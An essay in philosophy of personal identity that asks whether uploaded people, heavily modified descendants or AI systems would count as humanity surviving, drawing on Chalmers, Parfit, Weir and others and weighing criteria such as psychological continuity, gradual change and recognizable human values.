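Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sets out an argument that destructive uploading is fatal even if the upload is conscious. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming him. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the old brain and body, and DigiDave, the upload. The argument has two premises:

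- If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
- If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain is intact, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.

It follows that a scan that destroys Dave's brain kills him and puts a digital twin in his place.

The premise about the intact brain is hard to deny. BioDave would keep the house and the friends, because he is Dave. If DigiDave were also Dave, then BioDave and DigiDave would have to be the same person, even though one could be in pain while the other felt nothing. The case for the other premise is that DigiDave is exactly the same whether or not the brain survives. It seems odd that destroying something in another room could turn him into Dave.

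Closest-continuer theorists accept the oddity. They hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits. BioDave is the closest continuer while he exists, and otherwise DigiDave is. These theorists can therefore agree that the upload is not Dave in the harmless scan and still hold that Dave survives the destructive one.

A drawback of the closest-continuer view is that a person's survival depends on facts about somebody else. Parfit describes a machine that creates a replica of a traveler on Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. The closest continuer is presumably the man on Earth, so the traveler soon dies. If the machine had destroyed him at once, the replica would have been his closest continuer, and he would have woken up on Mars with forty years ahead of him.

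Chalmers thinks a better reply for the optimist is to treat the nondestructive scan as a case of fission. Dave divides, and he survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. Chalmers leans towards optimism but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is more confident about gradually replacing the brain with circuits.

Another objection, from the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, is that an upload can appear in a different country without crossing the space in between, which physical objects don't do. Chalmers replies in *The Singularity* that a university can do this too, because its governors can decree that it is in another town from that moment on. That seems right about universities, but people may be too different from universities for the comparison to hold.

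### Copying a thousand people

The clause against branching has strange results when a whole population uploads. Suppose 1,000 people are each uploaded once, and the process preserves everything that Parfit's theory requires. Under the theory, all 1,000 survive. If the technicians instead run two copies of each person, Ann's uploads, Ann 1 and Ann 2, can't both be Ann, because they would then be the same person as each other. Neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is Ann. The same goes for everyone else, so under the theory none of the 1,000 people survive, even though every memory and intention is present twice among the 2,000 uploads.

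| Copies made | Uploads running | Survivors with the non-branching clause | Original people whose mental life continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One of 600 people, two of 400 | 1,400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Two of each person | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Under the clause, running a second copy of everyone would count as wiping out the population. Backups are one reason people find uploading attractive. Read strictly, the clause would allow people to store a backup, but switching it on while the other copy was running would be fatal.

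Switching to another kind of continuity wouldn't obviously help. Gustafsson (2019) points out that physical continuity and continuity of experience can typically branch too, at least in principle.

David Lewis tried to remove the problem by dropping the clause. On his account, if Ann is going to have two uploads, two people shared her body until the scan. The 1,000 people who walked into the clinic were therefore really 2,000, and all of them survive. That gives the right verdict on the guarantee, but it makes the number of people alive today depend on how many copies someone will make of them later.

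Parfit (1993) argues that identity is not what matters in survival. Identity is a one-to-one relation, because one person can't be identical with two different people, but what matters in survival need not be one-to-one. People have lived through the loss of half their brain, so if surgeons moved one half of a man's brain into a new body and the other half perished, he would presumably survive. If both halves were successfully transplanted, Parfit argues, it would be absurd to mourn him, because "a double success" can't be a failure.

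Parfit holds that what matters is relation R, which Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, describes as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, found that Parfit's argument fails against its intended target, the claim that what matters is being identical with someone who is alive at the later time, and then developed a version that works.

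Parfit's answer is the sensible one for a survival guarantee. A court checking whether humanity has survived can count the original people whose mental lives continue in at least one later being, as in the last column of the table. That count is 1,000 in every case. The court doesn't have to decide which of Ann's two uploads owns her house, as a probate court would.

### Weir's dilemma

Giving up identity has a drawback, though. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that people who hope to live on as posthumans need two incompatible views of what a person is.

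Some people want to become posthuman to escape death and enjoy what comes afterwards. That makes sense if survival is a deep, all-or-nothing matter, as most people assume. Someone about to have half their brain replaced wants to know whether they will be the one who wakes up, and expects a yes or no answer. But the usual argument that a person could survive uploading is that a person is only a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which a computer could preserve. If so, it is partly up to us how much of the pattern has to remain for the result to count as the same person. Weir follows Parfit in concluding that it then cannot matter very much whether the upload is you.

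In one reply, Ernest Sosa compares the believer in uploading to someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is a solid with six square faces. That person has reason to start loving solids with six square faces, not to stop loving cubes. In the same way, someone who learns that survival consists in unbranched continuity should start valuing unbranched continuity.

Weir answers with a different example, in which a man prizes amethyst because he thinks it prevents drunkenness. When he finds out that it is ordinary purple quartz, he can reasonably lose interest. The two examples differ in whether the discovery undermines the original reason for caring. Survival seems closer to the amethyst case, since many people care about waking up tomorrow because they think it is something deeper than a resemblance between two sets of memories.

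Mark Johnston proposes a compromise in which identity usually matters, but in bizarre cases such as division, people may reasonably extend their self-concern to the resulting beings. Weir objects that uploading is one of those bizarre cases, so Johnston's concession applies to exactly the people who hoped to rely on identity.

The dilemma doesn't show that continuity is worthless. Parfit (1982) thinks Richard Swinburne went too far in claiming that if identity is nothing more than the various continuities, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die. Weir accepts that someone could value continuity for its own sake, but he has no such wish and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy.

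That preference suits a survival guarantee. A society can promise to keep humanity going without promising anyone that they personally will escape death, so it doesn't need the deep kind of survival that Weir thinks uploading can't guarantee. It couldn't use that standard anyway, because if survival depended on where a soul went, no scan or interview would reveal whether the eight billion uploads were the people who had gone into the machines. As Weir observes, even a superintelligent AI couldn't work this out, because the answer wouldn't follow from any physical or psychological facts.

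### Whether anyone would be conscious in there

It is hard to leave consciousness out of a guarantee that humanity will survive. A computer file can store the fact that Ann once swam in a cold lake, but most versions of the psychological theory require someone who can remember what the swim was like. Chalmers holds that if all that remained of him was an upload that could not be conscious, he would arguably not exist.

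Biological theorists think that consciousness depends on living tissue, or something very similar, so no upload could be conscious. Functionalists think it depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and that those parts could just as well be made of silicon. Chalmers is closer to the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but nobody knows how a brain could be either, and he sees no difference in principle between them that would explain why only one could be.

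In his main argument, he supposes that engineers replace a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that send and receive exactly the same signals. The person would behave as before throughout and keep insisting that they were conscious. There are three possibilities for their experience.

Conscious experience might vanish suddenly when engineers replace a single neuron with a chip. Chalmers finds this the least plausible possibility, because the engineers could divide that step into ten smaller ones and ask the same question. Either the experience fades over the ten steps, or it disappears when they replace a fragment of a neuron.

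A person's consciousness might fade during gradual uploading. Halfway through, the person might see in black and white, or hear but not see, yet still describe a red sunset and believe they were seeing it. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a conscious being whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about its own experience.

The remaining possibility is that consciousness stays as it was, right up to the last neuron. If so, a complete upload is conscious too.

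A biological theorist can resist the argument at the fading stage. The chips guarantee the same sentences about the sunset whether or not anyone sees it. Perhaps the conscious part of the person and its conscious beliefs shrink along with the tissue, while the chips produce more and more of the talk. There would then be a dwindling subject attached to a machine that produces the speech, rather than a rational subject who is badly mistaken about the sunset. This picture is disturbing but coherent, and Chalmers grants that it is logically possible for the process to turn everyone into a zombie, his word for something that behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

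He also assumes that chips could duplicate what neurons do. If some process in a neuron is impossible to compute, the replacement can't begin.

Chalmers predicts that partial uploads would convince most people that uploads are conscious, because few would believe that a friend with a half-silicon brain had stopped feeling anything. That is probably true, but people would be convinced even if the biological theorists were right that uploads can't be conscious, since the friend would behave the same way. If those theorists are right and all eight billion people upload, nobody conscious will be left to notice the mistake.

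### Opinion and technology

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers around the world, about 1,000 answered a question on whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards death, and 27.5% towards survival.

This is a little surprising, because the psychological view of identity was the most popular in the same survey, with 44%, against 19% for the biological view. Doubts about consciousness may explain part of the gap. More philosophers, 35%, thought a person would survive a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds a new one from new matter. The new body has a living brain, so this case doesn't raise the question of whether silicon can be conscious. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, but only 33% favored it.

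None of these philosophers could test their answer, so the majority view is weak evidence about what would happen to Ann. It is stronger evidence that a society couldn't treat uploading as clearly safe.

The uploads discussed in these arguments are far beyond current technology. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, showing about 140,000 neurons and the connections between them. Researchers have used it to run simplified simulations that predict how some of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits respond. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. As of 2026, nobody has emulated a whole mammalian brain.

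A map of the connections would not be enough, because neurons change as they are used. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield has argued that this would make uploading very difficult. Chalmers replies that an emulation could include the chemistry behind the changes, and that the extra detail is a difference of degree. His rough timetable allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells well, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for bodies and surroundings. He offered it before AI systems could do much to help with the research, so it may prove too slow.

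### From surviving people to surviving humanity

Humanity would not necessarily have survived uploading even if all eight billion people came through the scan alive and conscious.

Humanity can survive without any particular person surviving. Nobody alive in 1850 is alive now, and humanity has not ended. A newborn does not remember her mother's life or carry out her grandmother's plans. If later beings counted as humanity only when they were psychologically continuous with someone alive when the promise was made, ordinary birth and death would break the promise within about 120 years.

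Trying to save the criterion by letting the chains run from one person to another would let in the comparison case, which a criterion based on personal survival seemed well suited to exclude. A granddaughter uses her grandmother's recipe, and a student finishes a proof that her teacher began. These links are real and do a lot to hold humanity together, but AI systems also use human recipes and finish human proofs.

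Personal survival may not be sufficient for humanity to survive. "Human" might work like "child" and describe a stage that a person can outlive. Every child in a primary school may live to be eighty, but by then none of them will be a child. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to hold that someone would survive even if engineers replaced their whole cognitive architecture, provided they replaced one component at a time and each stage was continuous with the last. After enough of these changes, the person might have no human emotions, no sense of humor and no interest in company. They could still be the same person, but it would be much less clear that they were still human.

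The survival of many individuals may not be enough for humanity to survive either. Parfit compares persons to nations, and holds that a nation's existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. If every French citizen survived but they were scattered across the galaxy and never spoke to one another again, it would be odd to say that France still existed. Eight billion uploads who each lived alone in a private simulation would raise the same doubt about whether humanity had survived.

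Many people can't believe that there might be no answer to whether they will wake up tomorrow, but few would be troubled to hear the same about the survival of a nation or a club. Parfit imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Unless the old club had a rule about this, there may be no fact about whether it is the same club, even if we know everything that happened. Humanity seems more like a club than a person in this respect. A guarantee of humanity's survival could supply the missing rule, as long as it was written before the uploading, merging or heavy modification took place.

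### Children copied from nobody

Personal continuity does not settle whether the new digital minds that uploads create would count as surviving humanity. If eight billion uploads never died and the digital population grew by 2% a year, there would be about 58 billion minds after a century, and some 50 billion of them would not be continuations of any earlier person.

Ordinary children don't remember their ancestors' lives, but no one doubts that they are human, because they descend from human parents. A digital child might have no genes and no birth, so descent might not settle whether she is human. If the criterion covers only the uploads, humanity ends when the last of them is deleted, even if the 50 billion digital descendants mourn her, speak her language and tell stories about her parents.

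That seems too harsh. But being made by uploads can't be enough to count as surviving humanity, since the AI systems in the comparison case were made by people and don't count. Someone who wants to count the digital children but not the AI systems needs another difference between them. Perhaps uploads would raise the new minds as sons and daughters, or model them closely on human minds. Either might be a good reason to count them, but neither involves psychological continuity.

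### What "we" are

Sauchelli argues that we should ask what we are before asking what would count as our extinction. Writers on existential risk worry about what might happen to "us" and to "humanity", and he assumes that the two words refer to the same things. A world of computers would contain none of us if we are animals, but it might contain many of us if we are minds.

Sauchelli sees that an animalist answer limited to *Homo sapiens* is too narrow for writers such as Bostrom and Greaves, who don't think evolving into a new species need be a catastrophe. He therefore defines a wider category, H, which includes members of *Homo sapiens* and biological organisms of other kinds that are properly related to *Homo sapiens*. Proper relation includes ancestry, and it may also require the traits a successor would need to appreciate and develop human culture.

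Category H gives a good account of a redesigned species, but it excludes every upload. Sauchelli points out that transhumanists who expect to live on in a computer can't consistently use H to define the extinction they want to prevent. He also challenges H with a case in which the environment collapses and people survive only by replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with machinery. They may later return to biological bodies. An animalist who relies on H has to say that humanity died out once the operations were complete.

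If we are minds, whether such descendants would count as surviving humanity depends on what a mind requires. On some versions of the psychological view, the relevant mental states require a biological nervous system, and Sauchelli suggests that supporters of these versions could amend H to include anything that has a suitable one. On a functionalist version, an AI system with the right kind of consciousness and continuity could be one of us, and we might not be extinct even if only such systems remained. Sauchelli doubts that any current AI system qualifies, because he isn't convinced that consciousness of our kind is possible outside biology.

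He also argues that if our survival depends on continuity of memory, then anything that broke everyone's memories at once would be an existential risk. Suppose a virus erased everyone's personal memories overnight but left their language, skills and characters intact. On a theory that relied on memory alone, all eight billion people would have died. Parfit's version avoids this result because he thinks the other continuities can carry a person through complete amnesia. Even if the memory theory were right about each person, the people who woke up would find their houses, read their diaries and start again, so it would be perverse to say that humanity had ended.

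Sauchelli's argument seems to have a weak point, because knowing what sort of thing each of us is doesn't settle which other things of that sort belong to humanity. Visitors from another planet might also be conscious minds with continuous memories, but that wouldn't make them part of humanity. The words "properly related" in his definition of H address this problem for organisms. The functionalist version needs a similar condition for minds, but a theory of personal identity can supply one only for minds that were once particular human beings.

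### Uploads, descendants and AI systems

The original uploads pass the test of psychological continuity if they are conscious, if any reliable cause of continuity will do, and if a second copy of Ann doesn't count against the first. A court would have good reason to accept the last two conditions. Whether the uploads are conscious remains an open question, and a mistake about it would be fatal to everyone. If they pass, they also pass the test of biological descent, because that test depended on this one. But this would only mean that the people who were uploaded had survived, and humanity would need more than that to outlast them.

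The heavily modified descendants fail the criterion of psychological continuity from the first generation. The first edited child has no memories of her parents' lives, so she is not psychologically continuous with anyone who lived before her, but the same is true of any unedited child. Since the criterion does not distinguish edited children from unedited ones, a court should rely on some other criterion for the 40 generations.

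The AI systems in the comparison case fail for a better reason. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall and later learns from his companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout, but this isn't a real memory because it comes from what his companion told him, not from the experience. An AI system that has read a million diaries is in much the same position with regard to the lives they describe, and it is not strongly connected to any one of the people who wrote them.

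Reconstructing people from records could blur this line. Chalmers considers whether a superintelligent AI could rebuild Einstein from his writings, recordings and medical records, and allows that an optimist could see the result as Einstein waking from a long coma. A close enough reconstruction would pass under the version of Parfit's theory that lets psychological continuity have any cause. The systems in the comparison case still fail because they don't reconstruct anyone in particular. But if they later reconstructed someone well enough, that person might be humanity's first survivor, even after being dead for centuries.

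## Gradual and abrupt change

Many people who would never agree to a destructive scan are less afraid of reaching the same result slowly, by having doctors replace the brain with circuits a little at a time. People often feel the same way about whole populations. A new species taking over next year would look like the end of humanity, but the same species emerging from human families over a thousand years might look more like humanity growing up. The criterion of gradual change relies on this difference. It counts later beings as humanity if a series of small steps connects them to the people of today.

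### Four things "gradual" can mean

People might call a change gradual for any of these reasons:

- Its steps are small, so each stage differs little from the one before.
- It takes a long time.
- The old and the new overlap, so newcomers join something that the old members are still running.
- Those who undergo each step endorse it.

Slow changes in a family or a country often have all these features, so it is easy to treat the features as one. More unusual changes can have some of them without the others.

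| Change | Small steps | Long duration | Overlap | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes evolve into humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tiny devices replace a willing patient's neurons one by one in an afternoon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| All parents choose children with 40 generations' worth of edits at once | No | No | Yes | Yes, by the parents |
| Each generation approves a slightly altered design for the next, then dies before machines raise it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by the parents |

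An adult patient can endorse each operation on her own brain. Parents have to endorse an edited child's design beforehand, because the child can only approve or object once it is done.

Small steps can also add up to a very large change. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the features of today's people that its parents still had, and lost features never return. After n generations, 0.99^n of the features remain. Half are gone by generation 69, and about 37% are left after 100 generations. An engineer could reach the same point by removing 63% of the features at once, and the heavily modified descendants could reach it in 40 generations if each generation kept about 97.5%.

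This arithmetic counts improvements as losses. A generation that replaced human eyesight with something better but very different would move further from today's people than one whose eyesight got slightly worse. Still, if a slow route and a fast route lead to exactly the same beings, anyone who thinks humanity survives only on the slow one has to explain why the route matters.

### Replacing a brain by degrees

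Chalmers gives the best-known argument that a person could survive gradual uploading. Engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. A month later they replace another 1%, and after 100 months nothing biological is left. The argument has two premises:

- Each month, Dave after the operation is the same person as Dave before it.
- If that is true every month, Dave at the end is the same person as Dave at the beginning.

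The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity. The first is plausible because replacing 1% of a brain seems too small a change to matter, and Chalmers can make the steps even smaller. A critic of the first premise would eventually have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill someone. Since neurons die all the time, people might then be dying in ordinary life without knowing it.

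A critic could say instead that Dave dies gradually, surviving almost completely from one month to the next but less and less over longer periods. Chalmers sees no good reason to prefer this view to the view that Dave exists throughout. The critic's view would also suggest that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain is slowly killing everyone.

Chalmers adds an argument from experience. If Dave stays awake, replacing one neuron won't interrupt his stream of consciousness. If no replacement interrupts it, a single stream runs from beginning to end, and Chalmers takes that as very strong evidence that there is a single person throughout.

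If Dave can survive the process over 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is to replace the whole brain at once, so the argument for gradual uploading also supports instant uploading. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. A ship is still the same ship if its owners replace its planks over the years, whereas a duplicate they build from scratch is arguably a new one. But he isn't sure how far the comparison applies to people, because the question about the ship seems partly about how we use words.

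Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject the idea that the intermediate stages matter. They assume that slow replacement and a destructive scan would produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and argue that both procedures should therefore be judged the same way. They link the two through a third procedure, in which billions of tiny devices learn what the neurons do and then replace them all at once.

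Unlike gradual replacement, a destructive scan seems to move the mind somewhere else. Wiley and Koene reply that even a device right next to a neuron does its work 10 to 100 microns away. Over the brain's 86 billion neurons, those distances add up to 860 to 8,600 kilometers, so they ask why a few more meters across a room should matter. The total proves little, since if everyone in a stadium moved over one seat, the crowd as a whole would barely move. But Wiley and Koene don't need the total, because no particular distance looks like the point at which survival would turn into death.

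Wiley and Koene make the same argument about speed. Even "slow" replacement isn't very slow. Finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and Dave's 100 months would still require about 330 a second. Someone who accepts that rate but rejects instant replacement has to find a rate above which Dave dies, or a range over which faster replacement makes the result less and less Dave. Wiley and Koene think it is simpler to suppose that the rate makes no difference. Their argument is compatible with gradual and instant replacement both being fatal, but they favor the view that both preserve the person.

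The argument's weak point is its assumption that identical products must have the same identity. An atom-for-atom copy of the Mona Lisa would not be the painting Leonardo made, because it would have a different history. Wiley and Koene object that nothing could ever detect a link between a person's identity and the speed of an operation. That is true, but a camera in the operating room could record the history, and the two sides disagree about whether that history matters.

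Parfit compares two ways of replacing a man's brain. In one, a surgeon performs 100 operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain with a replica of that part. In the other, the surgeon removes all the parts before inserting any of the replicas. The finished brains are exactly alike, and the only difference is that in the first case the new parts spend some time joined to the old ones. It is hard to believe that the man's survival depends on this. Someone who thinks that people are animals could insist that it does, because a living body survives by absorbing new material while it keeps working, but even on that view the speed of the replacement doesn't matter.

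Weir doubts that Dave would survive even the slow procedure. Weir thinks he himself could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego bricks, Chalmers's circuits do the work of the neurons they replace. Weir answers that this helps only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

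Weir also takes up two objections from Corabi and Schneider. First, Chalmers expects friends and relatives to accept gradually uploaded people as survivors, but they would accept a replica just as readily if they couldn't tell the difference. Second, a stream of experience could continue without a gap even if it began as Dave's and ended as someone else's, just as a baton can go all the way round a track without any single runner carrying it the whole way.

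These arguments imply that the speed of replacement matters very little to survival. If preserving the brain's functions is enough for survival, a fast procedure that preserves them should be as good as a slow one. If it isn't enough, slow replacement still kills Dave, only over a longer time. Chalmers's advice to choose gradual uploading is still sensible, because a patient who doesn't know which theory of identity is true should prefer the procedure that counts as survival under more of them.

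### Apes, llamas and a fast simulation

Some opponents of replacing humanity with AI apply a similar idea to populations. They would accept an extremely gradual improvement of humanity if each generation came from the last and endorsed it, and if nobody was replaced at any particular moment. They compare this to apes evolving into humans, and contrast it with a case in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat and the llamas eventually become intelligent and morally good. The llamas then sterilize the chimpanzees without violence and inherit the planet.

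Pace doesn't explain why something clearly ends in the llama story but not in the other one. Even if the llamas took a million years to become intelligent and then sterilized only one chimpanzee in a hundred each generation, they would still supplant the chimpanzees.

Endorsement doesn't explain the difference either. Humans' ape ancestors never endorsed the changes to their lineage, because they didn't know about them, while chimpanzees in a story could grow fond of the llamas and agree to make way for them. The two stories differ on the part of the condition that requires each generation to come from the last, which is the criterion of biological descent.

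Critics of the condition ask what would happen if the same evolution took place much faster. Suppose a family uploads, and a computer runs the lives of its descendants at a million times normal speed until the latest generation comes out and repopulates the world. Forty generations, which might otherwise take 1,000 years, would pass in less than nine hours. Inside the simulation, the changes between generations would be just as small, parents would still raise their children, and every generation could endorse the next.

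One answer is that this might be acceptable if the simulation had no faults, the uploads really were the people they copied, and everyone along the way lived a full life. The last condition matters because parents value their children for their own sake, not just as a way of getting grandchildren.

That seems right, but it implies that outside time doesn't matter to survival. Outside time still matters because anyone who wanted to object to the changes would have to do so before the next morning, by which time 40 generations would have passed.

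### The heap and the Combined Spectrum

Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. If that is always true, someone could remove grains one at a time until only one was left and still have a heap. This is the sorites paradox. The chain in which each generation can interbreed with the next has the same structure, and so does Chalmers's argument about Dave.

Wiley and Koene deny that the paradox of the heap undermines their argument. They reply that the reasoning about sand must contain a mistake because everyone agrees that a single grain isn't a heap. Nobody has shown that a scanned person and a slowly replaced person differ in identity, so their argument may contain no such mistake. This reply is fair, but it doesn't work when the two ends of a series obviously differ.

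In Parfit's Physical Spectrum, a series of imagined cases, surgeons replace some proportion of a man's cells with exact duplicates, from none in the first case to all in the last. According to Parfit, the view most people find least implausible is that the man would survive in every case.

In the Combined Spectrum, the new cells differ from the ones they replace. In the first case, the surgeons do nothing. A little further along, the man wakes up with a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life, a new enjoyment of acting, and eyes that look slightly more like hers. Near the far end, the person who wakes up is almost exactly like Garbo at 30, but with a few of the man's habits and memories. In the last case, the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter.

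The man obviously doesn't survive the last operation. If there must always be a definite answer about whether he survives, then at some point in the series replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Surgeons couldn't find that point by experiment, because even the first patient to believe he was not the original man would have no reliable basis for his belief. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that such a point exists. He concludes that in the middle cases it is an empty question whether the patient is the same man, because anyone who knew which cells and traits remained would already know everything about the case.

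Gradual uploading is more like the Physical Spectrum, since the matter changes but the mind stays much the same. Forty generations of redesign are more like the Combined Spectrum, because bodies and minds both change. Someone defending gradual uploads may be able to say "it was humanity all along", but that answer becomes less plausible for modified descendants as the changes accumulate.

A version of this argument for whole populations shows that small steps can't be sufficient for survival. Suppose a series of generations starts with people today and ends with Torres's paperclip maker. In each generation, engineers replace a few human traits with the machine's, so that people differ only slightly from their parents, caring a little less about company and a little more about paperclips. If small steps were enough for survival, the final machine, which turns everything into paperclips, would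 count as surviving humanity.

### Nations

Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, says that a nation's survival just consists in several kinds of continuity, which may be demographic, territorial, cultural or political. These can hold to different degrees, so the question of whether a nation still exists may have no answer.

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives the example of the Norman Conquest. After 1066, England had new rulers, but most of its people were the same and lived in the same places. As Weir points out, whether England was still the same nation depends on how much continuity we demand, and any choice will be partly arbitrary.

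Humanity also seems to have several kinds of continuity, and in the hard cases some hold while others fail. Uploads might keep human culture and institutions but stop having children in the ordinary way. Modified descendants would keep the line of parents and children but might lose interest in everything their ancestors wrote. The AI systems in the comparison case might maintain the cities, libraries and laws with no humans among them. In some of these cases, we could know how far each kind of continuity held and still find no definite answer to whether humanity had survived.

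Some verdicts are still better than others under this comparison. Present-day France is the same country as the France of ten years ago, and ancient Carthage no longer exists. Similarly, it's plain that a slightly healthier generation of people would be humanity and that a planet of paperclip makers wouldn't.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A survival guarantee could set a cutoff within the unclear cases, as laws often do. The cutoff would depend on what the society compares each generation with.

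A rule with a moving baseline compares each generation with its parents. Suppose the rule allows each generation to lose up to 5% of its parents' features, and each loses 1%. No generation breaks the rule, but after 100 generations only about 37% of the original features remain.

A rule with a fixed baseline compares every generation with the people who made the promise. If the rule requires at least half of their features to remain, generation 69 breaks it, about 1,700 to 2,100 years after the promise.

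Resetting the baseline from time to time hardly helps. If the society resets it every ten generations and requires 90% of the features present at the last reset to remain, it passes each test with slightly more than 90%. After ten such periods, the share of original features remaining is again 37%.

A moving baseline corresponds to psychological continuity, which requires only an overlapping chain of connections, while a fixed baseline corresponds to psychological connectedness, which is how strongly each generation is directly connected to the first.

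Parfit explains the difference with an example about relatives. The birds outside his window are his relatives, since he and they share distant ancestors, but that doesn't mean a man who leaves his money to his relatives should give the birds as much as his children. Parfit argues that it isn't irrational to care less about an important relation when it holds to a lesser degree. The people who made the guarantee could therefore reasonably care less about generation 100 than about generation 5, because so much less would connect them to it. Comparing each generation with a fixed baseline shows how much of that connection has been lost.

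It is less clear that a fixed baseline measures survival. Wiley and Koene note that a man of eighty may have nothing left of the identity he had as a child, yet nobody thinks the child has died. If survival were measured against that childhood identity, he would have counted as dead long ago.

The line is also arbitrary. Generation 68 would keep 50.5% of the original features and generation 69 just under 50%, and nobody could seriously believe that humanity existed in one but not the other. Parfit argues that a line of this kind through the Combined Spectrum would have no rational or moral significance in itself, because we would have chosen it arbitrarily between two cases that hardly differ. It would be irrational to consider one case as good as ordinary survival and the next as bad as death.

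Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody matures overnight, because courts need a rule and any sensible age is better than none. For the same reason, it makes sense to let a fixed baseline determine when a society must stop editing and hold a vote, but this doesn't show that humanity ends at that point.

A fixed baseline also needs a list of features to measure, and the pace of change does not determine which features belong on it. Measured against a baseline set in the year 1000, people today would probably pass on genes and mental capacities, but many would fail badly on customs and beliefs.

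### A criterion or a safeguard

Abrupt change need not end humanity. Suppose every child born in the year 2100 had the traits that the modified descendants would otherwise have reached in generation 40. If that generation would count as humanity after 1,000 years of small steps, these children seem to count too. They would also be more closely related to people today, as their children or grandchildren. Making the change so quickly would be reckless, and the people who would have lived in the generations between would never exist, but humanity could still survive it.

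Gradual change is neither sufficient nor necessary for survival, but one benefit is that it gives people more chances to refuse. If a change is spread over forty generations, parents in each generation can refuse to continue it, whereas a single redesign can be refused only once.

But their agreement is limited evidence of what people today would accept, because generation 30 would judge the next round of edits with tastes that 30 earlier rounds had shaped. A majority's endorsement can also hide a minority's objections. If most people came to see having an unenhanced child as abuse, they might forbid it, even for those who disagreed. A government could also alter its population slowly without asking anyone, so a slow pace is evidence of consent only if people had a real opportunity to stop the change.

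Slow change also gives people time to correct mistakes, but how much time they need depends on the mistake. If an edit caused an illness that appeared only at sixty, the first people to fall ill might already have grandchildren who carried the edit. Small losses that build up over centuries would be harder to notice, because each generation would take what it grew up with as normal. A society would need to keep good records of what people were like at the start to catch these losses, and the original genetic sequences to undo them.

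Overlap between old and new members is more plausibly part of survival itself than slowness is. Clubs and nations last by taking in new members while old ones are still there to teach them, and if that stops, it becomes doubtful whether they have survived. But overlap can't determine which newcomers count as members, since the llamas in the story lived alongside the chimpanzees for a long time.

### Applying the test

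The original uploads change abruptly, because each person goes from a living brain to a computer in one procedure. Spreading the scans over a century would make the change gradual for the population but not for any individual. If technicians replaced each person's neurons one by one instead, the uploads would meet a requirement that change be gradual. But if both methods led to the same eight billion minds, it would be strange for humanity to survive only one of them. Whether humanity survives should depend on whether the people do, which is a question of psychological continuity. Gradual replacement would still be the better policy because patients could stop halfway, although their reports couldn't settle whether they were still conscious.

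The heavily modified descendants easily pass the test of gradual change, because each generation differs only a little from its parents, the whole change takes at least 1,000 years, and parents raise the children whose edits they chose. But they would pass just as easily if the edits slowly removed their ability to reason, so passing gives a court little reason to be confident that they count as surviving humanity.

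A court that judged by pace alone would also have to accept the AI systems in the comparison case as surviving humanity if they replaced people gradually. If each human generation were half the size of the last, a population of eight billion would take about 33 generations, or 800 to 1,000 years, to dwindle to one person. AI systems could take over the work one job at a time, and people might endorse every step. The court could exclude the systems by requiring each generation to be born of the last, but it would then be applying the test of descent.

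## Recognizable human values

The criterion of recognizable human values counts successors as humanity if and only if people today would recognize enough of the successors' concerns as their own. Ancestry, bodies and the speed of the change make no difference. The criterion would exclude paperclip makers who cared about nothing that people care about now, although they could pass the test of gradual change if engineers edited humanity slowly enough.

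A court couldn't apply this until someone had settled which values count, how much change is acceptable and whose recognition matters.

### Filling in the definition

Humans care about their children, their friends and fairness, but they also care about revenge, rank and humiliating their rivals. If every human concern counted, successors who no longer enjoyed cruelty would be slightly less human than successors who still did. Few people would want to guarantee that such concerns survive. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, mentions LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer, two writers on gene therapy who wanted to moderate human aggression. A sensible list would contain only concerns that people have and would also want their descendants to have, so it would make humanity look somewhat better than it is.

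A test of whether successors keep enough human concerns can't rely only on how many they keep. Suppose the list had 20 concerns and successors had to keep 15. Successors who lost only their concern for other people's suffering would pass, while those who lost interest in sport, cookery, fashion, gardening, gossip and dancing would keep only 14 and fail. A workable version would have to name a few concerns that successors must keep and make the rest optional.

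People of today could judge descendants by their current values. This gives the most definite answers, but it builds today's prejudices into the test. People of today might judge better after learning more and thinking it over, but nobody can assemble a group of such people, and they might reach values that the rest of us wouldn't recognize. If each generation judged only the next, the standard would shift over time, and the paperclip makers would again count as surviving humanity.

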